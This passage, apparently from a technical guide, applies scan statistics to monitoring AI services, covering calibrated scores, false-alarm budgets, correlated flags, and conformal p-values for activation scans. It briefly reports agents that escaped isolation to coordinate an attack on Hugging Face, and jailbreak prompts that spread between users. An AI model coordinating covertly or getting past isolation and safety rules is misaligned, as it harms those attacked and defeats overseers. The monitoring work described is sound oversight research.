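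A reasonable compromise is to simulate counts with the variance seen in past weeks, then check how often real past weeks would have exceeded the resulting threshold.

### Correcting the score as well as the threshold

A high enough threshold controls false alarms, but the scan can still return the wrong subset. Wang and colleagues studied this problem in graphs where each node has a p-value and the scan searches for a connected subset with more small p-values than expected by chance.

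The highest Berk-Jones scores in the networks with no pattern ranged from about 132 to 2,677, and the subsets that produced them were far too large. Of the three cutoffs tested (0.01, 0.05 and 0.09), the loosest produced the highest score in all four networks. The original Berk-Jones score is biased towards large subsets and loose cutoffs, so a small real pattern must outscore these large subsets to be found.

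The cause is the comparison built into the score. The original score, N × KL(k/N, α), compares the observed share of small p-values, k/N, with α, the share expected in a subset chosen at random. The calibrated score is

N × KL(k/N, α′)

where α′ is the share expected in the best connected subset of the same size when there is no pattern. Wang and colleagues estimated α′ for each size and cutoff from 200 random copies.

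In one of their examples, they planted a pattern in 100 nodes of a network of 7,066 Wikipedia users linked by votes, so that 75% of those nodes had p-values at or below 0.01. These nodes had an original score of 289, but the scan selected a subset of 900 nodes that scored about 1,100, with 74.4% of them having p-values at or below 0.09. Even with no pattern in the network, the best subset of 900 nodes would be expected to have 69.9% of its p-values at or below 0.09. Using 69.9% as the baseline, instead of the original score's 9%, reduced the larger subset's score to 4.47.

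The calibrated scan chose a smaller subset that scored 62.26. The paper reports a precision of 72% and a recall of 69% for this subset, compared with 8% and 75% for the original scan's choice. It also reports that the new subset had 202 nodes, which must be inconsistent with the 72% precision, because 69 correct nodes out of 202 would be a precision of only 34%. Either figure is still far better than 8%.

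The table shows results on the same network, averaged over 50 simulations at each strength. In these simulations, the planted pattern shifted the measurements used to calculate the p-values, and strength is the size of that shift in standard deviations.

| Strength | Precision, original score | Precision, calibrated score | Recall, original score | Recall, calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
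| 1.5 | 7% | 23% | 63% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 71% | 96% | 60% |
| 5 | 11% | 97% | 100% | 97% |

The original score has high recall because it selects so much of the network. An investigator would find nearly every affected node, mixed with about nine times as many unaffected ones. Calibration makes the result usable when the pattern is strong, but at moderate strength the calibrated score misses four in ten affected nodes.

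Calibration made less difference to whether the scan raised an alarm. At a 5% false alarm rate, the calibrated scan detected every planted pattern. The same search with the original score detected 94% of the weakest patterns in the Wikipedia network, 96% of the weakest in a network of physicists, and every pattern in the other comparisons. For this search, ranking the highest score among the highest scores from simulations was nearly enough to detect a pattern, and calibration mainly helped to locate it.

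Wang and colleagues also compared their scan with six existing methods, using the F-score, which combines precision and recall. The scan averaged 0.603, compared with 0.451 for the best existing method. These averages cover different data because the existing method was too slow for the larger networks. On the two networks where both ran, the scan averaged about 0.63 and the existing method about 0.45.

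An operator who calibrates must still simulate the maximum, because the scan still chooses the best size and cutoff. Calibration also takes a lot of computing. The 200 copies of the Wikipedia network would take about 89 hours on a single processor. An operator can run them in parallel and reuse the results until the network changes, but a network of user accounts changes constantly. A formula that gives a lower bound for α′ took 59 seconds, though it was less accurate when patterns were weak.

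The real-world test used COVID-19 cases in 3,234 US counties from January to July 2020. The calibrated scan's top subset averaged 294 counties a week, compared with 566 and 632 for two other methods. Two weeks later, deaths in the calibrated scan's counties were 8.44 per 100,000 people, compared with 5.95 and 5.35 for the other two. The scans did not use data on deaths, so this is some evidence that the smaller subset captured the worst-affected places. But there was no list of true outbreaks to check against, and a method that selects fewer counties can more easily concentrate on those with the highest rates. Neither this test nor the one with planted patterns used data from an AI system.

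### Choosing a false-alarm budget

A simulated p-value applies to one scan, so a threshold based on it, unlike the betting test, does not allow for repeated checks. A monitor that scans every week at a 5% false alarm rate will average 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year, with a 93% chance of at least one if the weeks are independent.

Scans with long time windows are not independent, because a four-week window shares three weeks of data with the previous scan. One chance burst can therefore set off several alarms in a row. False alarms still average 2.6 a year, but they come in groups, so more years have none.

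The operator can instead start with a budget, meaning the number of false alarms that its staff can afford to investigate, and divide it by the number of scans:

false alarm rate per scan = false alarms allowed per year / scans per year

For one false alarm a year, a weekly scan needs a false-alarm rate of 1/52, or 1.9%, and a daily scan needs 1/365, or 0.27%. If the operator runs four different scans every week, perhaps on flags, complaints, log records and activations, each scan needs a rate of 1/208, or 0.48%. Measuring a rate that low requires at least 207 simulated copies, and preferably several thousand.

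If weekly scans are independent, a threshold that allows an average of one false alarm a year has a 64% chance of producing at least one in any given year. An operator that wants a 95% chance of a year without any needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per weekly scan.

A smaller budget makes real harm slower to detect. The table uses the 500 segments with a baseline of four flags each and assumes counts follow a Poisson distribution. The last column is for a fault that raises one segment's average to 15 flags a week.

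| Flags needed for an alarm | Weeks with a false alarm, per year | Chance of detecting the fault in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 19 | 82% |
| 13 | 6.7 | 73% |
| 14 | 1.9 | 64% |
| 15 | 0.5 | 53% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 43% |

Raising the threshold from 12 flags to 14 removes nine-tenths of the false alarms and lengthens the average wait for a true alarm only from 1.2 weeks to 1.6. That is probably worthwhile for a fault that produces clumsy translations, but if the fault produces dangerous medical advice, an operator might prefer to keep the threshold at 12 and investigate 19 false alarms a year.

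Disease surveillance researchers face the same choice. *in silico Surveillance* describes a daily scan for artificial outbreaks in a simulated population, tested at eight p-value thresholds from 0.033 to 0.001. If the p-values are accurate, the highest threshold would produce an average of one false alarm a month, and the lowest would produce one every three years or slightly less.

### Forming and testing clusters on the same data

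Clustering can act as a hidden search. Suppose an operator groups this week's flagged conversations by topic, notices an unusually large cluster, and tests whether its size could be due to chance. An ordinary test assumes that the operator chose the topic beforehand, but the clustering algorithm drew the topic's boundary where flagged conversations happened to be dense.

Suppose, for example, that topics lie along a line from 0 to 1 and that 100 flags are scattered along it at random. A window of length 0.05 chosen in advance contains five flags on average. But if the operator moves the window to the densest place, it will typically contain about 11. A Poisson test that doesn't account for this search gives a p-value of 0.014, although nothing is wrong. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which gives an algorithm many more ways to find a dense group.

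Splitting the data solves this problem. The operator randomly divides the flags into two halves, uses the first half to find the densest window, and counts the flags from the second half that fall inside it. If there is no pattern, the second half is no more likely to be dense there than anywhere else, so the expected count is 2.5 wherever the window is, and an ordinary test is valid.

Choosing the window on one half of the flags and testing it on the other reduces power. If a fault adds 20 flags on one topic to 80 scattered ones, the window covering that topic should contain about 12 flags from the second half, and the probability of 12 or more by chance is about 1 in 200,000. If the fault adds only eight flags to 92 scattered ones, that window has about six flags from the first half, while the densest window produced by chance alone typically has seven. The operator will then often choose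 the wrong window and find nothing unusual in the second half.

An operator could also split the data by time, forming clusters from last month's conversations and counting this week's flags in them. This suits a monitor that runs continuously, but as with frozen cluster centres, a new kind of use would stay hidden until the following month. Whichever split the operator chooses, the two parts should not share users. Otherwise, one person's repeated complaints could create a cluster in the first part and appear to confirm it in the second.

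An alternative that keeps all the data is to repeat the clustering on every shuffled copy, like any other step of the search. That may be too expensive if a language model has to read and label the conversations each time. Another option is to cluster all conversations by topic without using the flags, and then count the flags in each cluster. Because the flags did not influence the boundaries, the clusters can serve as a fixed list, as long as their usual flag rates come from other data. But the operator could not use the same week's data to test whether a cluster contained unusually many conversations, because those conversations determined its boundaries.

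Splitting works only if the operator decides on the test before looking at the second part of the data. An operator who tries 20 random splits and reports the one with the smallest p-value has started another search. So has one who changes the number of clusters after a disappointing result and tests again on the same second part. To try again safely, the operator needs new data, which a busy service will usually have by the following week.

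## Dependence between reports and between log entries

Most of the thresholds described so far assume that one flag does not make another more likely. In AI incident reports and logs, that assumption is often false. Ten flags with a single cause may be little more evidence than one flag, but a scan that assumes independence counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

### Where the dependence comes from

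One person can produce many entries, like the user whose nine copied complaints were enough to trigger the betting test. Merging duplicates removes exact repeats, but not ten different attempts by one person at the same forbidden request.

Flags from separate accounts can also have the same origin, because prompts spread between users. When somebody posts a prompt that gets round a chatbot's safety rules, hundreds of people may paste it in over the following days.

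Press coverage has a similar effect on incident reports. An article about a chatbot's bad tax advice makes readers check the advice they received and report it. Their complaints may all be true, but they arrive in the same fortnight, and mostly from the country where the article appeared.

A model update can affect many segments at once. If an update makes the chatbot use more medical terms, and the safety classifier reacts to those terms, flags rise in every language in which people ask about their health.

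AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can also act together. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. A log with one entry per agent would contain about 700 entries for this one event.

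### Thirty flags from three accounts

The segment with 30 flags against an expected four had a Poisson probability below 10⁻¹⁵. Suppose the operator now discovers that flags on this service always come in bursts of ten, with each burst from a different account. An average of four flags a week then means 0.4 accounts a week, and the 30 flags came from three accounts. The probability of three or more is

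1 − e^(−0.4) × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4²/2) = 0.008

The segment still has 7.5 times its usual number of flags, but there is far less evidence that anything has changed. In an ordinary week, about four of 500 segments will have three or more such accounts, or about 40 of 5,000.

The alarm limit of 14 flags was strict enough for 500 segments when flags were independent, but it no longer works. Two accounts are enough to exceed it, and about 31 segments will have at least two accounts every week. The operator would have to wait for five accounts, or 50 flags, to bring the chance of any false alarm back below 4% a week.

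### The variance factor

A general formula shows how much dependence matters. Suppose log entries come in groups of m, and any two entries in a group have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that a flag on one entry gives no information about the other, and 1 means that the two always agree. If v is the variance of a single entry, the variance of the group's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv:

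mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the entries were independent, their total would have a variance of mv, so dependence multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. For bursts of ten entries with a correlation of 1, the design effect is 10. The segment's variance rises from 4 to 40 and its standard deviation from 2 to 6.3, so 30 flags are about four standard deviations above the baseline instead of 13.

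In a large group, even a very small correlation can greatly increase the variance of the flag count. All 2,000 conversations in the segment share a language and a model version. If any two of them have a correlation of 0.001, this multiplies the variance by 1 + 1,999 × 0.001, or about 3. A correlation this small would be hard to notice by comparing two conversations, but it arises if the segment's underlying flag rate varies from week to week around 0.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points.

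Real bursts vary in size, and the largest ones add most to the variation in flag counts. If accounts are independent, bursts inflate the variance by a factor equal to the average squared burst size divided by the average burst size. Suppose 90% of flagged accounts have one flag each and the other 10% have 31 each. The average is four flags per account, but the factor is about 24. An operator who assumed that every account had four flags would greatly underestimate the variation.

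All of these can cause overdispersion, the excess variance that also appeared in the AI incident counts, and so can under-reporting. *Spatial Scan Statistics for Models with Excess Zeros and Overdispersion* explains that areas with poor data collection can have more zero counts than the usual models allow, which increases false alarms elsewhere in the scan. The same could happen with AI incident reports if speakers of one language cannot find the complaint form.

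### Why a search is more sensitive than a single test

Overdispersion has its largest effect on extreme counts, which a scan relies on. The table gives the probability of reaching various counts in a segment with a baseline of four, for Poisson counts and for negative binomial counts whose variance is twice the mean.

| Flags | Poisson | Variance twice the mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 11% | 17% | 1.6 |
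| 9 or more | 2.1% | 7.3% | 3.4 |
| 14 or more | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 157 | 83 |
| 18 or more | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 1,300 | 3,000 |

For one segment chosen beforehand, with a limit of nine flags, ignoring the extra variance raises the false alarm rate from 2% to 7%, which is bad but tolerable. At the limit of 14 flags used for 500 segments, ignoring it makes false alarms 83 times as likely in each segment. Larger searches need still higher limits, and the method in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* examines thousands or millions of overlapping combinations of place and time.

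Scans also add segments together, so small dependencies can accumulate. If the ten segments that had 70 flags in total against an expected 40 are independent, the probability of a total that high is about 1 in 90,000. But if something they share, such as a software component, makes their flag rates rise and fall together by about 25% from week to week, each segment's variance increases only from 4 to 5, which an operator could easily overlook. Any two segments then have a correlation of 0.2, so the variance of the total is 10 × 5 × (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 140 instead of 40, and the probability of 70 or more flags rises to one or two in a hundred. With a few hundred such groups, several will reach that level every week.

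Restricting the search to related segments doesn't remove this problem, because segments that share a language, topic or component also share harmless influences. The search therefore concentrates on groups whose counts tend to rise together.

### False alarms in correlated data

Loh and Zhu (2007), in *Accounting for Spatial Correlation in the Scan Statistic*, studied this problem for Kulldorff's scan, using disease data. In their model the count in each area follows a Poisson distribution, but the expected count contains a random term Z:

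log(expected count) = constant + log(population) + Z

Z represents all relevant factors that nobody recorded, and its values are similar in nearby areas. The model can also include known influences, such as age.

They prove that a count of this kind has a heavier upper tail than a Poisson count with the same mean. For example, suppose a segment averages two flags in half of all weeks and six in the other half, or four overall. The chance of 14 or more flags is about 0.36% in a busy week and practically zero in a quiet one, so the overall chance is 0.18%, or 1 in 550. For a segment that always averages four, the chance is 1 in 13,000. The quiet weeks don't offset the busy ones, because 14 flags are already so unlikely at an average of four that lowering the average to two barely reduces the overall chance.

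When Z varies only slightly, the proof covers any count more than one above the mean, which includes every threshold a monitor would realistically use. Positive correlation between areas strengthens the effect.

Loh and Zhu measured the effect by simulating cases in the counties of New Mexico with no real clusters, creating 1,000 datasets for each setting. They ran the ordinary scan on each dataset and counted how often it gave a p-value of 0.01 or less. This happened about 1% of the time without Z, as it should, but up to 80% of the time with Z. In that group of simulations, the standard deviation of Z was at most 0.1, so underlying rates typically differed from normal by no more than about 10%. When the standard deviation was only 0.01, the false alarm rate still reached 7%.

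Such small variations matter only when counts are large. A 10% spread in the underlying rate increases the variance by 4% when the baseline is 4 flags, but makes it five times as large when the baseline is 400. This problem therefore affects operators that scan small segments less than those that scan whole languages or products.

False alarms were most common when the correlation extended over fairly short distances. When it extended very far, the counts in all the counties rose and fell together, which affected Kulldorff's score less because it compares each area with the rest. Overdispersion without correlation also produced too many false alarms.

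### Brain cancer and chickenpox

Loh and Zhu also analysed 1,175 real cases of brain cancer in New Mexico from 1973 to 1991. In 1991, people in Los Alamos became concerned about an apparent rise in deaths from brain tumours. The scan found a cluster of seven counties with a p-value of 0.009 when it made no allowance for correlation or for residents' age, sex and race. Loh and Zhu then used the cases up to 1982 to estimate how much the counties normally varied together, and simulated 999 datasets with the same correlation. The highest score for 1983 to 1991 had a p-value of 0.25 when compared with these datasets.

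Kulldorff and colleagues had earlier adjusted for age, sex and race, without modelling any correlation, and obtained a p-value of 0.07 for their most likely cluster in these data. So at least some of the apparent dependence came from demographic differences between areas. An AI operator would likewise do well to include known influences, such as the share of medical questions in each language, in its baselines before modelling any remaining correlation.

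The other example was chickenpox in the 22 regions of France, as reported by a network of doctors. The ordinary scan found a cluster significant at the 5% level in 109 of the 117 four-week periods from 1997 to 2005, and the p-value was 0.001 or less in 108 of them. Used as an alarm, the scan would have gone off almost every month, which is too often to be useful. After Loh and Zhu allowed for the correlation found in 1996, only two periods were significant at the 5% level.

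Two is fewer than the six expected by chance if the p-values were accurate, so the correction may have been too strong. Loh and Zhu also looked for unusual peaks in each region's own history. They found 12, only one of which matched a period the corrected scan had flagged. Without a list of true outbreaks, they could not tell which method was right.

Because they had tested so many periods, they then estimated an upper limit on the probability that each of the three strongest results was a false alarm. The limits were 26%, 12% and 17%, all above their standard of 10%. Seasonal changes may have inflated these figures.

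### A correction in five steps

The correction replaces the independent counts in the simulated copies with correlated ones:

1. Run the ordinary scan and set aside anything that looks like a cluster. Loh and Zhu suggest a lenient cutoff of 0.1, so that doubtful clusters are left out too.
2. Estimate the correlated model from the remaining data.
3. Simulate many datasets from that model, scan each one, and record the highest score.
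4. Compare the scores in the real data with those simulated maximums, and decide which clusters are still significant.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the clusters found in step 4 are much the same as those set aside in step 2.

In both examples, they used a simpler version that treated an earlier period as normal.

In simulations, the correction reduced false alarms considerably, but not to the intended level. When Loh and Zhu gave it the true parameters instead of estimates, the false alarm rate was close to that level. They attribute the remaining excess to the difficulty of estimating how far the correlation extends. Adding 32 locations and making cases five times as common reduced the uncertainty in that estimate by 40%, but an operator monitoring a rare harm can't make cases more common.

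There is no proof that the method's estimates become accurate as data accumulate, and the method requires that real clusters make up at most about a tenth of those detected. An update that damaged a chatbot's performance in half of its languages would violate this requirement. The method also leaves the score unchanged, because recalculating it under the correlated model would take too much computing. The scan therefore still chooses its subset as if the counts were independent. Loh and Zhu expected this to reduce power slightly but left the question for later work.

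### Comparing the remedies

Simulating from a correlated model is one of several ways to handle dependence, though not the simplest. Each method requires an assumption about what normal dependence looks like and makes some real faults harder to detect.

| Remedy | Assumption | Faults it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count accounts or events instead of flags | Accounts or events are independent, and the operator can identify them | Those that affect a few users many times |
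| Divide scores by a variance factor | The factor is right for each segment, and segments are independent of each other | Those in segments with less dependence than the factor allows for |
| Simulate from a correlated model | The model describes normal dependence correctly | Those that resemble normal dependence |
| Shuffle whole accounts or blocks of time | Accounts or blocks are exchangeable | Weak ones, when there are few accounts or blocks |

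Counting accounts instead of flags can increase power when a fault affects many people. Suppose flags normally come in bursts of ten, and a new fault gives 15 users one bad answer each. The segment will usually have between 15 and 25 flags that week, well short of the 50 required for a valid alarm on flags. But at least 15 accounts will have flags, compared with an expected 0.4, and five are enough to raise an alarm on accounts. If the fault instead gives two users 50 bad answers each, only the count of flags raises an alarm.

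One account can cover many people. A business that connects its translation app to the model may have a single account and thousands of customers, and counting accounts would treat them all as one person. To count them separately, the operator needs an identifier for each end user, which the business may be unwilling to supply.

Counting related records as one event works for copied prompts, but not for reports prompted by press coverage. People who complain after reading an article have usually suffered separate harms, so merging their reports would hide some of those harms. Dating each report by when the harm occurred breaks up the burst of reports that follows the article without merging them.

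A quasi-Poisson model keeps the Poisson mean but lets the variance be a multiple of it. The simplest way to use one is to divide each Poisson score by that multiple. The segment with 30 flags scores 34, and dividing by 10 gives 3.4, the same score as three accounts against an expected 0.4.

Zhang, Zhang and Lin (2012), in *Spatial scan statistics with overdispersion*, found that a quasi-Poisson scan produced far fewer false alarms than the ordinary one on simulated overdispersed data. Both scans found a main cluster in records of infant deaths in Jiangxi, China, but only the ordinary scan found a second one. They advise caution about any cluster that the quasi-Poisson scan does not confirm.

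Dividing every score by the same number makes no difference if the operator sets its threshold from past weeks, because past scores shrink by the same proportion. Dividing scores helps when the threshold comes from Poisson simulations, or when the operator can estimate a separate divisor for each segment. It doesn't account for correlation between segments, so an update that affects ten languages can still cause a false alarm.

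Loh and Zhu's model handles correlation between areas, but it needs a measure of the distance between them. They used the distance between regional capitals and acknowledged that good transport might link places that are far apart. For AI segments, the obvious links are shared components and updates. An operator could simulate each update as a random change to the flag rates of all the segments it affects, with the size of the change based on earlier updates. With only 12 earlier updates, the estimated spread of these changes could easily be wrong by a fifth.

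An alternative is to remove the correlation before scanning. Ahmed, Cucala and Genin (2019), in *Spatial Autoregressive Models for Scan Statistic*, do this for continuous measurements, which for a chatbot could be average classifier scores. They subtract from each value a multiple of the average of its neighbours' values:

filtered value = value − ρ × (average of neighbours)

Here ρ measures how strongly a place is correlated with its neighbours. In simulations based on 94 French administrative areas, the ordinary scan's false alarm rate rose sharply as this correlation increased, while the filtered scan's stayed about the same. When Ahmed and colleagues added a real cluster of eight areas, strong correlation made the ordinary scan raise more alarms but also select the wrong areas more often. The filter still worked fairly well when the list of neighbours was slightly wrong.

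The ordinary scan found five clusters in the median incomes of 953 Paris districts, and the filtered scan found two. Both scans found the same poor cluster near Seine-Saint-Denis. The filtered scan dropped two other poor clusters and replaced two wealthy ones with a single cluster around the Eiffel Tower. The areas it dropped still had low incomes, so whether those clusters were errors depends on what the analyst wanted to find.

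No correction can recover information lost to dependence. *Scan Statistics Adjusted for Global Spatial Autocorrelation* (2022) notes that correlation makes real local clusters harder to detect and false ones more common. Thirty flags from three accounts contain roughly three accounts' worth of evidence, whichever method the operator uses.

An ordinary permutation moves each flag separately, which breaks up bursts. The operator can instead keep each account's flags together and shuffle the accounts. Suppose the three accounts are among about 200 with flags that week, and the segment has 0.2% of the service's users. If the shuffle assigns languages and products to accounts in proportion to their numbers of users, it will put three or more accounts in that segment about 0.8% of the time. This matches the earlier result without requiring an estimate of burst size.

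Chang and Rosychuk (2015), in *A Spatial Scan Statistic for Compound Poisson Data*, apply the same principle to emergency visits for asthma by children and teenagers in 70 health districts of Alberta, Canada, over six years. One child may make several visits. To create a copy of the data with no pattern, they keep each child's number of visits and assign the child to a district at random, with a probability proportional to the district's population. They scan the copy and repeat the process 999 times.

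This assumes that frequent visitors are no more common in one district than another when nothing is wrong. Chang and Rosychuk can relax the assumption by treating groups such as boys and girls separately. An operator could shuffle heavy users only among other heavy users. But Chang and Rosychuk warn that dividing the data into too many groups leaves some with no events and makes the results unreliable.

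If flags on Monday make flags on Tuesday more likely, shuffling single days understates how often busy spells occur by chance. The operator can instead shuffle blocks of several weeks, each longer than a typical busy spell. All segments need the same shuffled order. Otherwise, increases that one update caused in several segments will no longer coincide, and the shuffled copies of the log will vary too little.

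Long blocks require a long history. A year contains only 13 blocks of four weeks, so a test of whether the latest block is the most extreme cannot give a p-value below 1/13, or 7.7%, however bad that block was. An operator who scans weekly and accepts one false alarm a year needs a threshold of 1.9%. Reaching it would take 52 blocks, or four years of comparable data, and few AI products stay the same for that long.

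None of these shuffles works if the group of agents acting together is larger than the unit the operator shuffles. If 700 coordinated agents ran under 700 accounts, shuffling accounts would scatter them across the service, and their actual joint activity would look extremely unlikely by comparison. The operator would have to know which agents were acting together before it could treat them as one unit.

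### When the dependence is the harm

In that last case, the alarm would be right. The operator would urgently need to know what the flags revealed, even though they would not be 700 independent problems. Correcting the count by treating all the agents as one event would give a fair idea of how often such events happen, but it would hide the size of this one.

Misuse that spreads poses the same difficulty. Suppose a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safety rules appears on a forum, and 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 new accounts use it in five successive weeks. If the operator merges flags with the same text, it records one event in the first week and nothing afterwards. If the number of new accounts kept doubling, more than 1,000 would be using the prompt in the tenth week.

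Counting accounts without merging the text works better, but it is slow. If 100 accounts in that segment normally have flags each week, the standard deviation is about 10, and the total doesn't rise by three standard deviations until the fifth week. An operator that counts how many accounts share each text could notice the growth by the third week. The dependence is more informative than the total here, as it was when Clio found many accounts asking for the same search keywords.

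A model that allows for correlation can also treat the harm itself as normal. Chickenpox is contagious, so much of the correlation that Loh and Zhu removed was the disease spreading from child to child. They based their model of normal conditions on a year with its own outbreaks, so the corrected scan looked for outbreaks that were unusual even by that standard. This may be reasonable for a common childhood illness, but a model fitted to a year of chatbot data in which jailbreaks regularly spread would treat the next one as normal. Loh and Zhu point out that what counts as a hotspot depends on the model of the process without hotspots.

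Ahmed and colleagues separate two causes of correlation. Places may be similar because they share something that nobody measured, or because what happens in one place affects its neighbours, as in an epidemic. They designed their filter for the second case, so that a scan for pollution, for example, finds the source instead of the whole area downwind. A filter of this kind might help identify the group of users where a spreading prompt started. It would be a poor way to estimate how many people the prompt had reached, because it subtracts the part of each group's count that its neighbours explain.

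An operator can avoid choosing between these aims by keeping two records. The first is the number of separate events in each segment, where an event is a set of flags that share a user, text or coordinated group. Scanning these counts reduces the risk of mistaking one busy source for many. The second is the size and growth rate of each event, which the operator compares with earlier events. If the largest of the previous 200 events reached 40 accounts and a new one reaches 60, its empirical p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, provided that past and new events are exchangeable and the operator measures them all at the same age. Because a busy service has many events, this comparison needs its own share of the false-alarm budget.

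## Dependence between activations and between p-values

An operator can make the inputs to a scan independent by removing linked users and copied prompts, but the p-values calculated from those inputs still depend on each other. Units in a neural network respond together, so one input can produce many small p-values. The scan also compares every input with the same reference sample, so anything odd about that sample affects all the p-values.

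### Units that respond together

An unusually long or formal sentence may raise hundreds of activations, and a scan then counts hundreds of small p-values for one harmless property of the sentence.

Suppose a scan covers 100 units and, on a normal input, each has a 5% chance of a p-value at or below 0.05. If the units are independent, the number of these small p-values has a mean of 5 and a variance of 100 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75, so its standard deviation is 2.2. If instead the units' indicators (1 for a small p-value, 0 otherwise) have an average correlation of 0.05, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 and the standard deviation rises to 5.3. A count of 15 is then 1.9 standard deviations above the mean instead of 4.6.

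Correlation between units has a larger effect on probabilities. If the units are independent, about one normal input in 7,400 has at least 15 small p-values. Under a beta-binomial distribution, a common model for correlated yes-or-no outcomes, about 6% of normal inputs do. Among 100 normal inputs, the highest count is typically 11 with independent units and about 25 with correlated ones. A count of 25 has a Berk-Jones score of 22.5, which would be overwhelming evidence that an input is abnormal if the units were independent.

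A correlation of 0.05 between indicators isn't unusual. If activations are normally distributed, a correlation of only about 0.18 between them is enough to produce it. Two-tailed p-values can both be small even when one unit's activation rises and the other's falls.

Scanning more units hardly helps. In a layer of 4,096 units with the same average correlation, a normal input has a mean of about 205 small p-values, with a standard deviation of 200 instead of the 14 it would be if the units were independent. A count from 100 correlated units is about as informative as one from 17 independent units, and a count from all 4,096 is about as informative as one from 20. Scanning many inputs together doesn't remove the problem either. For 100 inputs and 100 units, the total has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 53 instead of 22, so correlation increases the standard deviation by the same factor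 as for one input.

### An unlucky reference sample

Suppose an operator's 99 reference conversations happen to include too few high classifier scores, so that 9% of new normal conversations, instead of 5%, get a p-value of 0.05 or less. About one operator in 20 would draw a sample at least this bad.

Among 1,000 new conversations with nothing wrong, this operator will find about 90 small p-values instead of 50. That would be 5.8 standard deviations above the mean if the p-values were independent, but it is only 1.8 because they share a reference sample. Bates and colleagues prove that any two p-values from normal inputs have a correlation of 1/(n + 2) when they share a reference sample of size n. The indicators of whether each p-value is small have the same correlation. For n = 99 it is 1/101, which multiplies the variance of the count by about 11.

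*Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) describes the dependence exactly, using a Pólya urn. Suppose the urn starts with five balls marked "small" and 95 marked "not small". Each new conversation corresponds to drawing a ball at random and putting it back with another of the same kind. The first p-value has a 5% chance of being small. If 20 of the first 100 are small, the next has a chance of 25/200, or 12.5%, because so many small p-values suggest that the reference sample is unrepresentative by chance.

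In an activation scan, every unit has its own reference values, but they all come from the same reference inputs. If those inputs happen to include too few long sentences, the p-values will be too small in every unit that responds to length.

### Which multiple-testing procedures remain valid

These empirical p-values are also called conformal p-values, after conformal inference, a family of methods that compare new data with a reference sample without assuming a distribution. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) notes that comparing many observations with one control group is a problem statisticians have studied since the 1950s. Sharing the control group makes some procedures invalid but not others.

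Fisher's combination test becomes invalid because its usual threshold assumes that the p-values are independent. The test adds up −2 ln(p) over all the p-values, so it can detect many mildly unusual conversations. The table gives its actual false alarm rate when the intended rate is 5%, calculated from the large-sample formulas of Bates and colleagues. The last column gives the rate that one operator in ten would exceed because of an unlucky reference sample.

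| New inputs per reference input | Average false alarm rate | Rate exceeded by one operator in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 11% |
| 1 | 12% | 36% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 31% | 99% |

The same result also applies to other tests that add up a function of each p-value, including a count of the small p-values. For a fixed subset and cutoff, the Berk-Jones and Higher Criticism scores depend only on that count, so their ordinary thresholds fail in the same way. One can correct Fisher's test by dividing the sum's distance from its expected value by √(1 + γ), where γ is the number of new inputs per reference input.

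The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure remains valid on average even though the p-values share a sample, because their dependence is positive, meaning that an unlucky sample makes them all smaller together. The procedure sorts m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most rα/m, and flags the first r inputs. This limits the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of flagged inputs that are normal, to α. Storey's correction estimates how many inputs are normal so that the procedure can flag more of the others. The corrected procedure can fail under positive dependence in general, but Bates and colleagues prove that it works for these p-values. The Bonferroni correction is valid under any dependence.

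The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would still be a poor way to find a small fault among many conversations. With 9,999 reference records, no p-value can be below 0.0001. For 1,000,000 conversations and α = 0.1, the procedure therefore flags either at least 1,000 conversations or none. It flags some only if the number of p-values at or below some cutoff is at least ten times the number expected by chance.

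Bates and colleagues also assume that the normal inputs are independent of each other and that each has one score. Their proofs do not cover thousands of p-values from the same input, so they do not justify applying the procedure to all the units in a layer.

### Protecting an operator with one reference sample

A guarantee that holds on average across reference samples doesn't protect an operator that has drawn a bad sample and will use it for months. Bates and colleagues raise each p-value enough to make it valid for at least 90% of reference samples. With 1,000 reference inputs, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible value rises from 0.001 to about 0.005. Once the reference sample is fixed, p-values from independent inputs are independent, so the operator can use the adjusted values in Fisher's test or any other procedure that requires independence.

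They tried the adjustment on standard datasets, testing either single records or batches of ten. For two of the datasets, the table shows the 90th percentile of the false share across reference samples. The false share is the proportion of flagged records or batches that were normal.

| Data and target | False share, ordinary | False share, adjusted | Anomalies found, ordinary | Anomalies found, adjusted |
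|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, single records, 20% | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits, single records, 20% | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Card fraud, batches, 10% | 12.6% | 9.4% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| Digits, batches, 10% | 14.1% | 3.3% | 96.8% | 81.4% |

The adjustment reduced power much less for batches, which is encouraging for localised harm, where the anomalies also come in groups. But the 90% guarantee applies to one score at a time, so in a layer of 4,096 units, about 410 could still have p-values that are too small.

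### Higher Criticism with correlated noise

Peter Hall and Jiashun Jin wrote two papers on how correlation affects Higher Criticism, and the results seem to conflict. In *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence* (2008), they found that correlation between close neighbours in a sequence makes little difference. When the correlation extends much further, the score behaves as if the data consisted of large blocks with only one independent value in each.

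For example, 10,000 values in blocks of 100 behave like 100 independent values, each counted 100 times. The alarm threshold has to be roughly ten times as high. The score also needs about 100 times as many affected values to work as well as it would on 100 independent values.

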